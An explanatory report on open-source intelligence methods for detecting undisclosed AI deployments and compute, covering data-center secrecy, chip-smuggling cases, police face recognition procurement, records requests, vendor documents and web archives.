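# Open-Source Intelligence Methods for Detecting Undisclosed AI Deployments and Compute

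## What is kept hidden, and what public evidence can show

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) means drawing conclusions from evidence that anyone can lawfully obtain, free or for a price. In the first half of the twentieth century, it consisted largely of listening to foreign radio and reading foreign newspapers. Researchers and journalists now also use it to find artificial intelligence that its operators have not disclosed.

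Open-source investigators look for undisclosed AI deployments and AI compute. A deployment is undisclosed if the operator has not told the public or the regulator about a system in use, such as face recognition software that a police force runs on its cameras. AI compute is the capacity of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. These chips may be in a data center or on their way to a buyer.

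Undisclosed AI deployments and undisclosed compute leave different traces. Software takes up no space, and police officers can use it from their own phones, so most of its traces are in documents such as contracts, invoices, budgets and sales brochures. A large cluster of running chips needs land, electricity and cooling. Satellite images can show signs of all three, but not what the chips are computing.

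### What counts as open evidence

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), gives the usual definition of open-source information. Information is open if any member of the public can observe, purchase or request it without special legal status or unauthorised access. People can observe a public webpage or a published photograph. They can purchase commercial satellite images and access to paid databases, provided the seller does not restrict them to groups such as the police. They can request government documents under freedom-of-information laws. Information obtained by asking another person online falls outside the definition, even when the person answers freely.

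Leaks and espionage fall outside OSINT because an outsider cannot lawfully repeat them. In July 2026, for example, the news site 404 Media obtained a document listing the surveillance tools available to US immigration officers, as Cushing reported on Techdirt. Nobody could have got that list by asking for it. The boundary is less clear once someone posts a leaked or hacked file, because anyone can then read it. OHCHR treats such a file as technically open but warns of legal and ethical limits on its use. Court papers are also hard to classify, because prosecutors gather their evidence with powers that no outsider has, but anyone can read an unsealed indictment.

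Testing a system's outputs, such as by questioning a chatbot to work out which model it uses, is a separate discipline that requires access to the system. The harder cases in OSINT concern systems that outsiders cannot access.

### Who withholds what, and why

Companies that build data centers are most secretive while they negotiate. University of Mary Washington sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies, which can conceal the real developer.

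Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) gives commercial reasons for secrecy: it protects sensitive information, wins developers better terms on land and subsidies, and lets them play one location off against another. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, told reporters that the main reason was securities law. The company is publicly traded, so news of a planned campus could expose local officials to insider-trading rules. Yet officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data center and posted the full deal online, which suggests that secrecy at this stage is partly a choice.

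Such secrecy also tends to be temporary. Applied Digital's Louisiana site appeared as "Project Lightning" in some of its NDAs, the earliest from December 2024, and the state announced the site in a press release in May 2026. The NDAs themselves can become evidence. Michigan Public reported that journalists used records requests to find at least 54 NDAs that Louisiana's elected officials had signed since early 2024 for data centers and other projects.

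Other commercial secrets have no end date. European Union law requires data center operators to report their energy and water use, but it also requires the authorities to keep each site's figures confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traced the confidentiality clause almost word for word to proposals from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. Even the regulators' data is incomplete, because only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had reported.

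Police forces have a different motive for hiding surveillance technology, which Gullo and Schwartz (2026), in *Cops Play Hide and Seek About Using Spy Tech to Avoid Scrutiny*, argue is to escape scrutiny and bad publicity. Stanley (2026) reports in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that New Orleans police secretly used live face recognition for two years without telling the people they arrested. Some courts have begun to limit this secrecy. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled that the state must disclose its use of face recognition in criminal cases (EPIC, *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use*, 2026). Such a duty informs defendants without giving the public a list of systems.

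US agencies must submit an inventory of their AI uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovExec (2026) reported that the resulting inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about twice the previous year's total. That count excludes the Pentagon's uses. The public learned from the Wall Street Journal, not from an inventory, that the military had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes.

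People who evade export controls fabricate evidence as well as withholding information. The United States requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, describes one alleged scheme to avoid this requirement. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, supposedly for itself. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to show auditors, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas before a government inspection. The defendants are presumed innocent, but if the allegations are true, both the purchase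 records and the warehouse stock indicated the wrong country. Investigators of chip smuggling therefore have to allow for misleading records as well as missing ones.

### Data centers and the units of compute

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers, with the equipment to power and cool them. In an AI data center, thousands of chips work on the same task and must exchange data quickly, so operators pack them close together in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 kilowatts for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Blown air cannot remove the heat fast enough, so liquid runs through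 metal plates fixed to the chips and carries it to a water circuit. Large outdoor machines, either chillers with rows of fans or evaporative cooling towers, then release it into the air. Less than half of the power an AI data center consumes reaches the chips, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*. The outdoor cooling equipment is the main reason a large site is hard to hide.

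Two measures describe the size of such a site. IT power is the electric power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more, according to Epoch AI. H100-equivalents (H100e) measure computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip, that would give the same peak performance. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

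Two sites with the same power capacity can have different amounts of compute, because some chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* puts that Nebraska site at 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts of IT power, while its entry *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts. Omaha therefore has about 840 H100e per megawatt and Horinger about 480, because Google's chips are more efficient. To estimate compute from a site's power, an analyst needs to know which chips are inside. Both the power and compute figures also measure capacity rather than actual use. Data centers typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, since machines stand idle or need maintenance.

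### Five questions

Of either target, an investigator may ask:

1. Does it exist?
2. Where is it?
3. How large is it?
4. Is it running?
5. Who uses it, and for what?

What is hard to establish depends on the target. It is hard to find out whether police software is in use at all, but the existence of a data center the size of a small town is often easy to confirm. Locating a deployed system means identifying which agency has it and the streets or databases where it operates, whereas locating a data center means finding its coordinates. The size of a deployment may be measured in cameras or searches, and that of a data center in megawatts or H100 equivalents (H100e).

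It is often a mistake to assume that a system is running because it has been bought or built. Stanley notes that Chicago and Detroit both invested in live face recognition but never switched it on, having realised how much opposition it would arouse. A finished data center can likewise be idle for lack of chips or a grid connection.

For compute, the hardest question is usually who uses a site. The entry for Google's Omaha site gives a location, an estimated size and a status ("operational"), but it marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI companies rent much of their capacity from cloud providers, and which company uses which building is often secret, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

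No single kind of evidence covers all five questions, as a rough comparison makes plain.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, budgets and other government records | That a public body bought a system, from whom, and for what stated purpose | Whether staff use it, and how |
| Vendor marketing and archived webpages | That a vendor claimed a customer or a capability at a certain date | Whether the claim was true, and whether it still is |
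| Volunteer mapping and internet scans | Where devices are, and whether they are online | What software analyses their data |
| Satellite images | Where a site is, how far construction has come, roughly how large it is | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Permits | Planned size, address, owner, backup power | Whether the builder kept to the plan |
| Trade, company and court records | Who bought or shipped chips, and how many | Where the chips are now |

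### From a lead to a finding

An investigation usually has four steps. In discovery, the investigator finds a lead, such as a news report, a rumour, an odd line in a budget or a patch of freshly cleared land. In collection, they gather relevant documents and images and save copies, because webpages change and disappear. In inference, they draw conclusions from this evidence, for example by estimating power from a count of cooling units. In corroboration, they look for an independent source that could have contradicted the result. Independence matters more than the number of sources, since five articles that repeat one press release are still one source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications are not enough on their own, and that satellite images provide a check that does not depend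 on the builder's word.

A Bloomberg investigation published in July 2025 shows the sequence and where it can stop. Its reporters examined investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings for data centers in Xinjiang, in western China, as summarised in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. They inferred that Chinese firms planned to install about 115,000 Nvidia chips of types that US rules barred from sale to China. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that the reporters also confirmed that one site, in Yiwu County, was under construction. The word "Secures" in that headline overstates the evidence. The documents established a plan, its location and its intended size, and the construction made the plan more credible, but none of this showed that any of the chips were in Xinjiang. US officials doubted that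 Chinese firms could obtain so many.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Any detection method can fail by missing real cases or by reporting cases that aren't real, which are called false positives. Its detection rate is the share of real cases it finds. Anyone who had taken Chicago's spending on face recognition as proof of a working system would have reported a false positive.

Detection rates for hidden AI systems and compute are difficult to calculate because nobody knows the total. Compute is a partial exception, since chip sales provide an independent estimate of how much exists. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, up from about 15 percent in November 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the database could be missing most of the world's compute or only about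 a fifth of it. The figure is also not quite a detection rate, because the researchers prioritize large sites and mostly skip those that opened before 2024. Police software has no obvious equivalent to chip sales data, so researchers who find forty systems cannot easily tell whether they have found most of them or a tenth.

An investigator who accepts weaker evidence will find more of the real cases but will also report more false ones. How much evidence to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A newspaper about to accuse a named police force has good reason to wait for a second document, while an analyst choosing which sites to photograph next can accept that a few will turn out to be ordinary warehouses.

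## Contracts, budgets and records requests

In many countries, public bodies must advertise large purchases and publish the winner's name. These procurement records (tenders, contracts, award notices and purchase orders) can show that a police force or an army wants an AI system months before it has one, but they are weaker evidence that anyone uses the system.

### From budget line to renewal

A purchase usually begins as a budget line with a sum and a purpose, often one as vague as "IT modernisation". The buyer then publishes a tender inviting companies to bid, normally with a specification that lists what the system must do. The specification tends to be the most informative document, because suppliers cannot price something the buyer has not described. The award notice names the winner and usually the price. Invoices show that the buyer paid, and sometimes how many cameras or user accounts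 it paid for. A renewal a few years later is better evidence of use than the original purchase, although some contracts renew automatically.

A British purchase of live face recognition left several of these traces. The software compares faces in a camera feed with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. In April 2024, BlueLight Commercial, a company that buys for UK police forces, published a *Prior Information Notice* (2024) asking suppliers what they could offer. The notice mentioned a possible national agreement but requested details only of systems mounted in vehicles. In November, BlueLight published the tender, *BLC0168* (2024), on a government website, with an estimated value of £20 million over four years. The earlier notice had been available there for seven months. Ten days after the tender appeared, the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2024) relayed a Guardian report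 under a headline announcing that the tender had "been uncovered", although it was already public.

In April 2025, BlueLight Commercial chose three suppliers from 13 bids: NEC Software Solutions, Digital Barriers and Bedroq. Its award notice, *BLC0168* (2025), again gives a value of £20 million, but no police force had yet spent anything. The award set up a framework agreement, which fixes the approved suppliers and terms but lets each force place its own orders. The £20 million was therefore closer to a maximum than a price. On a second government website, BlueLight Commercial recorded the value of the same award as "£0 to £20,000,000", which is more accurate but less useful for estimating spending.

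On July 31, BlueLight Commercial (2025) announced that West Yorkshire Police had ordered software, hardware and support for two mobile units, at £89,271.96 for five years. It published matching notices for Bedfordshire, Thames Valley and Hampshire, Greater Manchester and Surrey. If Surrey paid the same price as the others, the five orders came to about £446,000. Reporting the framework's £20 million value as spending would have overstated the total by a factor of about 45.

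Five orders for two units each add up to ten, the total also given by NEC Software Solutions, which won the orders. The company also says that the units are with seven police forces, whereas the notices name six as buyers, and that every territorial force in England and Wales can borrow them. Both facts are hard to get from the orders.

### How investigators search

The easiest searches are for names. An investigator who knows that NEC's product is called NeoFace Watch can look for that phrase, or for NEC, in tenders, council minutes and payment lists. Reference numbers are also useful, because searching for the number on one document from a purchase often turns up the rest. BlueLight gave its first notice the number BLC0168 in April 2024, and the police orders, published on a different website more than a year later, still cited it.

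Buyers assign category codes to help suppliers find relevant tenders, but the codes are a poor way to find AI purchases. BlueLight filed its tender under "IT services" and "Software package and information systems", which could also cover a payroll program. Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government website, lists another live face recognition purchase, for £140,234.40, under "Computer-related equipment", so a search restricted to software codes would have missed it. The purchase's reference number begins with BTP, the initials of the British Transport Police.

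Investigators who don't know the product have to search for technical phrases in the buyer's language, and choosing them takes care. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, searched Chinese tenders for *ping'an*, part of the name of the "Safe Cities" surveillance programme, but the word also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names. For its budget figures, ChinaFile replaced it with five longer phrases, such as the full Chinese terms for "safe city" and "safe campus", and required a keyword in the notice's title.

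### Large studies of Chinese tenders

ChinaFile's 2020 study, *State of Surveillance*, drew on the Chinese Government Procurement Network, a public website where central and local authorities advertise what they want to buy. Its researchers turned to documents because reporting on the ground in China had become so difficult. They kept a notice only if it contained a surveillance term, such as "facial recognition camera", and the buyer was a body responsible for monitoring people in public, such as a local Public Security Bureau, or an office overseeing such a body. The second condition removed many irrelevant purchases but also excluded surveillance by all other agencies.

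The search produced 76,375 notices posted between June 2004 and May 2020. One purchase can generate an announcement, a correction and a result, so the total is not a count of purchases. Only 22,061 notices were labelled as awards. About 7,000 came with attachments, some hundreds of pages long, and several hundred explained in detail why officials wanted the equipment, which is hard to find in any other public source.

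ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that surveillance notices grew by nearly 1,900 percent between 2010 and 2019. Some of that growth could reflect officials posting more of their purchases online, since ChinaFile found that some provinces posted diligently and others did not. It is also unclear how many tenders led to a purchase. Reuters later analyzed 50 tenders for software that compiles files on individuals and found winning bids for more than half (carried by the Taipei Times, 2022). The remaining projects may have collapsed, or the buyers may never have posted the result.

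Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have applied similar methods to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected award notices from 2023 and 2024 that contained any of a long list of Chinese terms, including those for "face recognition", "swarm" and "large model". They used two methods to classify each notice as AI-related or not. First, they checked the project title for further keywords, some of which, such as "hospital" or "drone, battery", counted against an AI-related classification. Second, they gave an OpenAI language model the notice and their definition of an AI-related purchase. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed, and a person read the notice if they did not.

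This left 2,857 notices and 1,560 winning organisations. The 2,090 notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, so most were for small projects. The most useful result is that close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership, and the US had sanctioned few of them. The researchers relied on what each company published about itself, so some of these firms probably do have ties to the state.

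The count of 2,857 is an imperfect measure of military AI. It omits classified contracts and some public ones from early 2023, and it is inflated by a definition that includes data collection, virtual reality and hardware that "may incorporate" AI. The trend is easier to defend because the researchers used the same definition in both years. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study gives 16 percent.

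Award notices show who sold a product but give little detail about what it does. Requests for proposal, issued earlier in the process, describe what the buyer wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these requests from the PLA. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for tools to make deepfakes or detect US ships. The requests were surprisingly explicit, probably because the PLA wanted bids from commercial firms that had never worked with it. None was for a major weapons system, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

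A request shows what a buyer wants, not whether the buyer received it. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, despite US export controls, and a PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek's language model for translation and flight path analysis. From such requests they conclude that the PLA "is acquiring" advanced US chips and is deploying Chinese commercial models. The documents they quote establish only that PLA units asked for both. They acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of US chips. Showing that the sixteen H100s arrived would require at least an award notice, and preferably a delivery record.

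### Asking for unpublished records

When a government does not publish its contracts, anyone can file a records request under a freedom-of-information law. The requester describes the documents, and the agency must release them, black out parts of them, or refuse and cite an exemption, such as those for trade secrets, personal privacy and police methods. It may also reply that it has no such records. After a refusal, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

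A records request works better when it asks for specific documents, such as contracts and invoices with a named vendor between two dates, because a clerk can search for them. A request for "all information about AI" invites a refusal. An agency that replies "no records" may still have the system. It may know the software by another name, another department may have paid for it, or the vendor may hold the documents.

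For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 records requests in 23 US states about six predictive algorithms used by local and state governments. They wanted to learn what policy choices the algorithms contained and how well they worked, but in almost every case they could not. Companies' claims of trade secrecy were part of the problem. A bigger problem was that governments had often failed to create the relevant records or obtain them from the vendor, and a better-worded request or a lawsuit cannot produce records that a government doesn't have.

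Contracts normally exist, but the New York City Police Department (NYPD) hid many of its own for years. Under a 2007 agreement with other city offices, it bought surveillance technology, including face recognition software, phone trackers and predictive policing tools, through confidential "special expense" contracts that did not need the city council's approval. It kept the contracts on paper in a single restricted location. In 2020, the council passed a law requiring the NYPD to report on its surveillance technology, and the city's Comptroller ended the arrangement.

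In autumn 2020 the Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, asked four city offices for records of the secret contracts. The results had little in common:

| Office | Response |
|---|---|
| Police Department | Refused the whole request |
| Comptroller | Thousands of pages, heavily redacted, in some cases including the vendor's name |
| Department of Investigation | 150 pages of replies to background checks on vendors |
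| Mayor's Office | No answer as of November 2025 |

The Comptroller's copies were incomplete because the NYPD had redacted them before handing them over years earlier. Even so, the contracts that the Legal Aid Society (2021) and another nonprofit, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, published in August 2021 were worth more than $159 million. One of them, from 2018, was with the face recognition company Idemia for almost $7 million, according to Biometric Update. A month later, with more contracts released, the Legal Aid Society raised the total to $277 million. Government Technology has since reported an estimate of $3 billion for all the contracts that the fund shielded between 2007 and 2020. Totals from released documents are minimums, and if that estimate is right, the first total covered only about 5 percent of the money.

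The NYPD at first refused the request, saying it did not "reasonably describe a record", although the Legal Aid Society had copied its list of document types from a 2010 agreement that required the NYPD to keep those documents. On appeal, the department added that the work would be too burdensome, and it maintained that argument in court. Its only witness testified that there were about 60 boxes of documents and that only he and one colleague had the expertise to approve redactions.

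An appeals court rejected the argument in *Matter of Legal Aid Socy. v Records Access Officer* (2025). The judges accepted that handling 165,000 pages was a considerable task, but the NYPD had not estimated how many needed redacting or explained why it could not train more staff. The filing system's secrecy also counted against the department, because it meant that all the documents were in one place. The judges gave particular weight to the 2020 law. The NYPD had since published policies describing its surveillance technologies, so it could no longer assume that contracts for them would expose secret methods. Requesters elsewhere can use the same reasoning when an agency has already publicly described a technology.

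Winning the case has produced few documents. The NYPD released 470 pages in August 2025 and 101 in November, together about a third of one percent of the total. At that rate, full release would take more than 140 years. *Secretive NYPD surveillance tech purchases made public* (Powelson, 2025) reports that the August batch shows the NYPD bought phone-tracking equipment from the Harris Corporation for $610,791 in 2009 and paid the company more than $1.2 million for further tracking systems in 2013. The November batch concerned a camera contract and came with a letter in which the supplier claimed that prices, quantities, manufacturers' names and part numbers were trade secrets. Without the manufacturer or part number, it can be impossible to tell whether a camera system includes face recognition.

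Narrowing a records request can help it succeed. In 2020, Amnesty International asked the NYPD for records on surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests. The request covered more than 30 million documents, according to ID Tech, and the NYPD refused it. After Amnesty sued, lawyers for the two sides negotiated the number down to about 2,700, and in 2022 a judge ordered their release. Amnesty International (2025) published the records five years after the original request, which is too slow for anyone who wants to know what the police are using now.

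Records requests can also produce evidence of use, which contracts rarely contain. In *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*, Wilding and Boffey used documents released by British authorities to show that police had scanned nearly 5 million faces in a year, about twice as many as the year before.

### What official registers leave out

Some governments now publish lists of the AI systems they use. The UK's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, collects public bodies' descriptions of tools that help make decisions about people. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) calls it one of the first of its kind in the world. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than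 two each. The US federal inventory averages about 64 uses per agency. Much of that difference probably arises because US agencies also list internal office tools.

An investigator can check an agency's AI register against procurement records by looking in the register for each AI system the agency has bought. A missing system may mean the agency broke the rules, but the system may also be exempt or not yet in use, so a records request is a better next step than an accusation. The register can also list software that procurement records miss because the agency's own staff wrote it.

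Outside checks of this kind have found substantial gaps in the UK register. In late 2024, the Guardian found that many departments had failed to list their AI, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. The centre saw some improvement the following year, but the register still lacked many high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified.

The largest omissions from these registers are deliberate. The UK's duty falls on central government departments and some of their agencies, so a complete register could still omit a local police force's face recognition vans. The US inventory has military and intelligence exemptions and does not cover state or local police. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot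 read. Procurement records are therefore often the better source on police and military systems, even where a register exists.

### Buying without using, and using without buying

Purchase records can be misleading evidence of use. Several British police forces bought body cameras that can run live face recognition and gave them to thousands of officers. All of these forces told reporters that they had never used the function, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police across UK equipped with live facial recognition bodycams*. The forces had an interest in giving that answer, and the contracts could neither confirm nor refute it. Checking it would require usage logs, deployment records or testimony from officers.

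A police force can also use technology it has not bought. In 2024, a year before placing its own order, Bedfordshire Police used live face recognition at a river festival with vans and officers borrowed from South Wales Police, according to an account by NEC Software Solutions. Bedfordshire's own contract began in July 2025, and its deployments began late that year. Someone relying on its purchase records could have wrongly concluded in 2024 that the force did not use the technology, and in the summer of 2025 that it did. Bedfordshire now helps neighbouring forces in turn, so their purchase records are also a poor guide to what they use.

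Free trials are even harder to trace. Clearview AI, which lets police search for a face among billions of photographs taken from the internet, offered trial accounts to individual US officers, who could sign up without a contract or an invoice. Their superiors did not always know. An agency can therefore search its purchasing files, find nothing, and mistakenly deny that its officers used the software.

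A system run by a private partner can also be missing from government contracts and budgets. The New Orleans police secretly used live face recognition without needing to buy it, because Project NOLA, a private nonprofit with its own camera network, sent alerts to officers' phones. Such a nonprofit generally has no duty to publish tenders or answer records requests. The police do, so their documents are more promising, including emails with the nonprofit, arrest reports and messages about alerts. An investigator has to know or suspect that the partnership exists before asking for them.

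### Records that disappear

Published records may later be deleted. Only 176 of ChinaFile's 76,375 notices came from Xinjiang, where the authorities were building an especially extensive surveillance system at the time. The region has nearly 2 percent of China's population but accounts for about 0.2 percent of the notices. ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some notices after journalists wrote about them. If so, the gaps are largest in the places that have attracted the most attention, and a map of the remaining notices would make Xinjiang appear to have little surveillance.

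The military requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online either. The researchers kept copies and quote from them, but they do not cite the originals because the documents are sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them. By contrast, for an earlier study of PLA contracts, published in 2021, CSET posted the raw award data for anyone to download. Withholding the citations may protect the source of the documents, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the quotations or translations.

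## Vendor marketing and archived webpages

Vendors publish product functions and customer names that the customers themselves would rarely release, because prospective buyers ask what a product can do and who else has it. A police force may prefer not to disclose that it uses surveillance software, for example, even though the company that sold it wants other buyers to know.

### What vendors publish

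Vendors write for several kinds of reader, and what they disclose depends on what that reader needs.

| Document | Intended reader | What it can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Case study | The next buyer | A named customer, a product and a use |
| Product page or manual | Buyers and installers | A model number and its functions |
| Test certificate | Business partners | Two companies' products and the functions tested |
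| Trade-show slide | Industry visitors | A function and a date, sometimes a customer |
| Patent | Patent offices and competitors | A company and a technique it has worked on |
| Job advert | Applicants | A company, a place and a current project |
| Staff profile | Recruiters | An employee, a customer and a period of work |

Few of these documents identify both the customer and what the product can do, so investigators often combine two. A contract may list only a camera's model number, while the manufacturer's manual describes its functions. Together they show that the customer owns a camera with those functions but not that anyone uses them, as with the British body cameras that can run live face recognition.

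Many of the best-known finds come from IPVM, a trade publication in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, that covers surveillance technology. For most of its history, its readers were industry professionals, according to The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China’s Surveillance State* (2023), but it has also worked with large newspapers on stories about Chinese surveillance companies.

In 2020, IPVM learned from a recruitment agency's job adverts that Hikvision, a state-controlled Chinese camera manufacturer, had run an AI training programme at a paramilitary base in Xinjiang. Chinese authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people, in the region. Another advert was for an engineer to work on "large-scale safe city projects" at Hikvision's office in the regional capital, which suggested that its surveillance work there was continuing. The adverts disappeared after IPVM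 asked about them, as did a map on Hikvision's recruitment site that marked a "Xinjiang R&D Center". IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* reports that the company then said it had no research institute in Xinjiang and had corrected its website. Archived copies prove that Hikvision published the map, but they don't show whether the map or the denial was accurate.

Software can contain similar evidence. According to Chinascope, IPVM found the label "EM_NATION_TYPE_UYGUR" in the code of a product that anyone could download from the website of Dahua, another large Chinese camera company. Dahua declined to comment, and the material disappeared from its website about 30 minutes after IPVM contacted the company. The label is harder to dismiss as sales talk than a brochure because it was written for programmers, but it doesn't show how well the software recognised anyone.

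Patents are weaker evidence because companies patent many things they never sell. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report by an IPVM employee, therefore presents patents alongside national standards and police tenders.

### Hikvision's camera page

In November 2019, IPVM reported that Hikvision's Chinese website was advertising a camera that could classify people by ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with at least 90 percent accuracy. Google's search results dated the page to April 2019, and the page itself showed the same date for its last update. The two dates may not be independent, because Google can take the date it displays from the page.

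Hikvision declined to comment and deleted the page within days of IPVM's enquiry. In April 2019, the New York Times had quoted an unnamed source who said Hikvision began phasing out minority recognition in 2018. The page, updated in April 2019, is evidence against that account, though not conclusive, since companies sometimes leave outdated descriptions online.

Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had removed a "recognition function" through a firmware update, effectively admitting that the function had existed. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* notes that the company offered no proof of this removal. It was also unclear which function Hikvision meant, because at a 2018 conference it had shown a different function that only sorted people into minority and non-minority.

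A purchase record then cast doubt on the removal. The government of Chengmai County, on the island of Hainan, bought a Hikvision product that included Uyghur detection in its "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. IPVM valued the contract at $6 million. The contract linked the capability Hikvision had offered on its product page to a named buyer. It is still unknown whether officials in Chengmai ever used it.

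### The Huawei and Megvii test report

In January 2018, Huawei reported on a test of whether face recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company, worked with Huawei's cameras and servers. Huawei listed dozens of "basic functions" that it had verified, including "Uyghur alert", which Megvii's software passed. Huawei marked the report confidential but put it on its public European website. IPVM found it there through a Google search and published it in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (December 2020). Anyone could have found the file the same way, so it counts as open-source evidence despite the marking.

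Huawei deleted the report soon after IPVM asked for comment. The company confirmed that the report was genuine by calling it "simply a test", and said that the software had "not seen real-world application". IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain of that but published no answer. Megvii said that it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, and it would not discuss the document on the record.

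Within days, the story led the French footballer Antoine Griezmann to end his sponsorship deal with Huawei and the head of communications at Huawei Denmark to resign. China's foreign ministry called it slander. The US State Department later cited media reports about the alarm in its annual human rights report. IPVM, its partner the Washington Post and the State Department all relied on the same test report, so they count as one source for the claim about Huawei. The test report is strong evidence that the companies had built and tested the function, but it names no police customer and doesn't show that anyone bought it.

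### A police customer in Delhi

Vendor documents can also reveal uses that purchase records leave out. *Looking Back at the Camera* (2025), an investigation by the Indian news site The Wire carried by the Pulitzer Center, examines the companies that supply AI to the Delhi police. One of them, Innefu Labs, had published a document called "Case Study Delhi Police". Its details matched a government equipment list, which shows that the force bought two of Innefu's face recognition systems in March 2018.

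According to tender documents released after a records request, the police would use the systems to match missing people with unidentified people who had been found, and to compare photographs from criminal investigations with their files. In a separate post, Innefu wrote that the police had also used its product to identify "potential rioters" during the 2020 riots in north-east Delhi. India's home minister told parliament in March 2020 that face recognition had identified 1,922 perpetrators from footage sent in by the public. His statement confirms that the authorities used face recognition after the riots, but their use of Innefu's product is the company's own claim, which the purchase makes plausible.

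On LinkedIn, Innefu named Delhi Police, Tamil Nadu Police and two national bodies as customers for another product, Innsight, which monitors social media. Such a list is a good starting point for records requests because it gives both the agency and the product name.

### How a web archive works

Vendors often delete pages once someone asks about them, so investigators depend on web archives. The largest is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, which has saved more than one trillion pages since 1996.

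An archive's crawler, a program that visits webpages automatically, saves a page's text along with the images and scripts the page loads. The archive timestamps each capture. In the Wayback Machine, the timestamp is part of the capture's address, where 20250211015148 means February 11, 2025, at 01:51:48. When someone opens the capture, the archive rebuilds the page from the saved parts and rewrites its links so that the browser fetches each part from the archive instead of the live website. *Client-side Reconstruction of Composite Mementos Using ServiceWorker* (Alam, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) calls the rebuilt page a "composite memento".

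Comparing archived captures of a page narrows down when it changed. If a vendor's customer page lists a police force on March 3 but not on June 20, the vendor removed the name between those dates. The first capture that lists the name shows only that the vendor had added it by then.

A capture is good evidence that a website sent certain content to the archive's crawler at a certain time. It cannot show that the content was true, or that human visitors received the same version. The crawler may miss anything that appears only after a click, such as a customer list behind a menu. The archive may also have saved a page's images on a different day from its text. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2015 paper titled *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*. The risk of mismatched dates is smaller for text alone, because the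 timestamp on the capture belongs to the main page.

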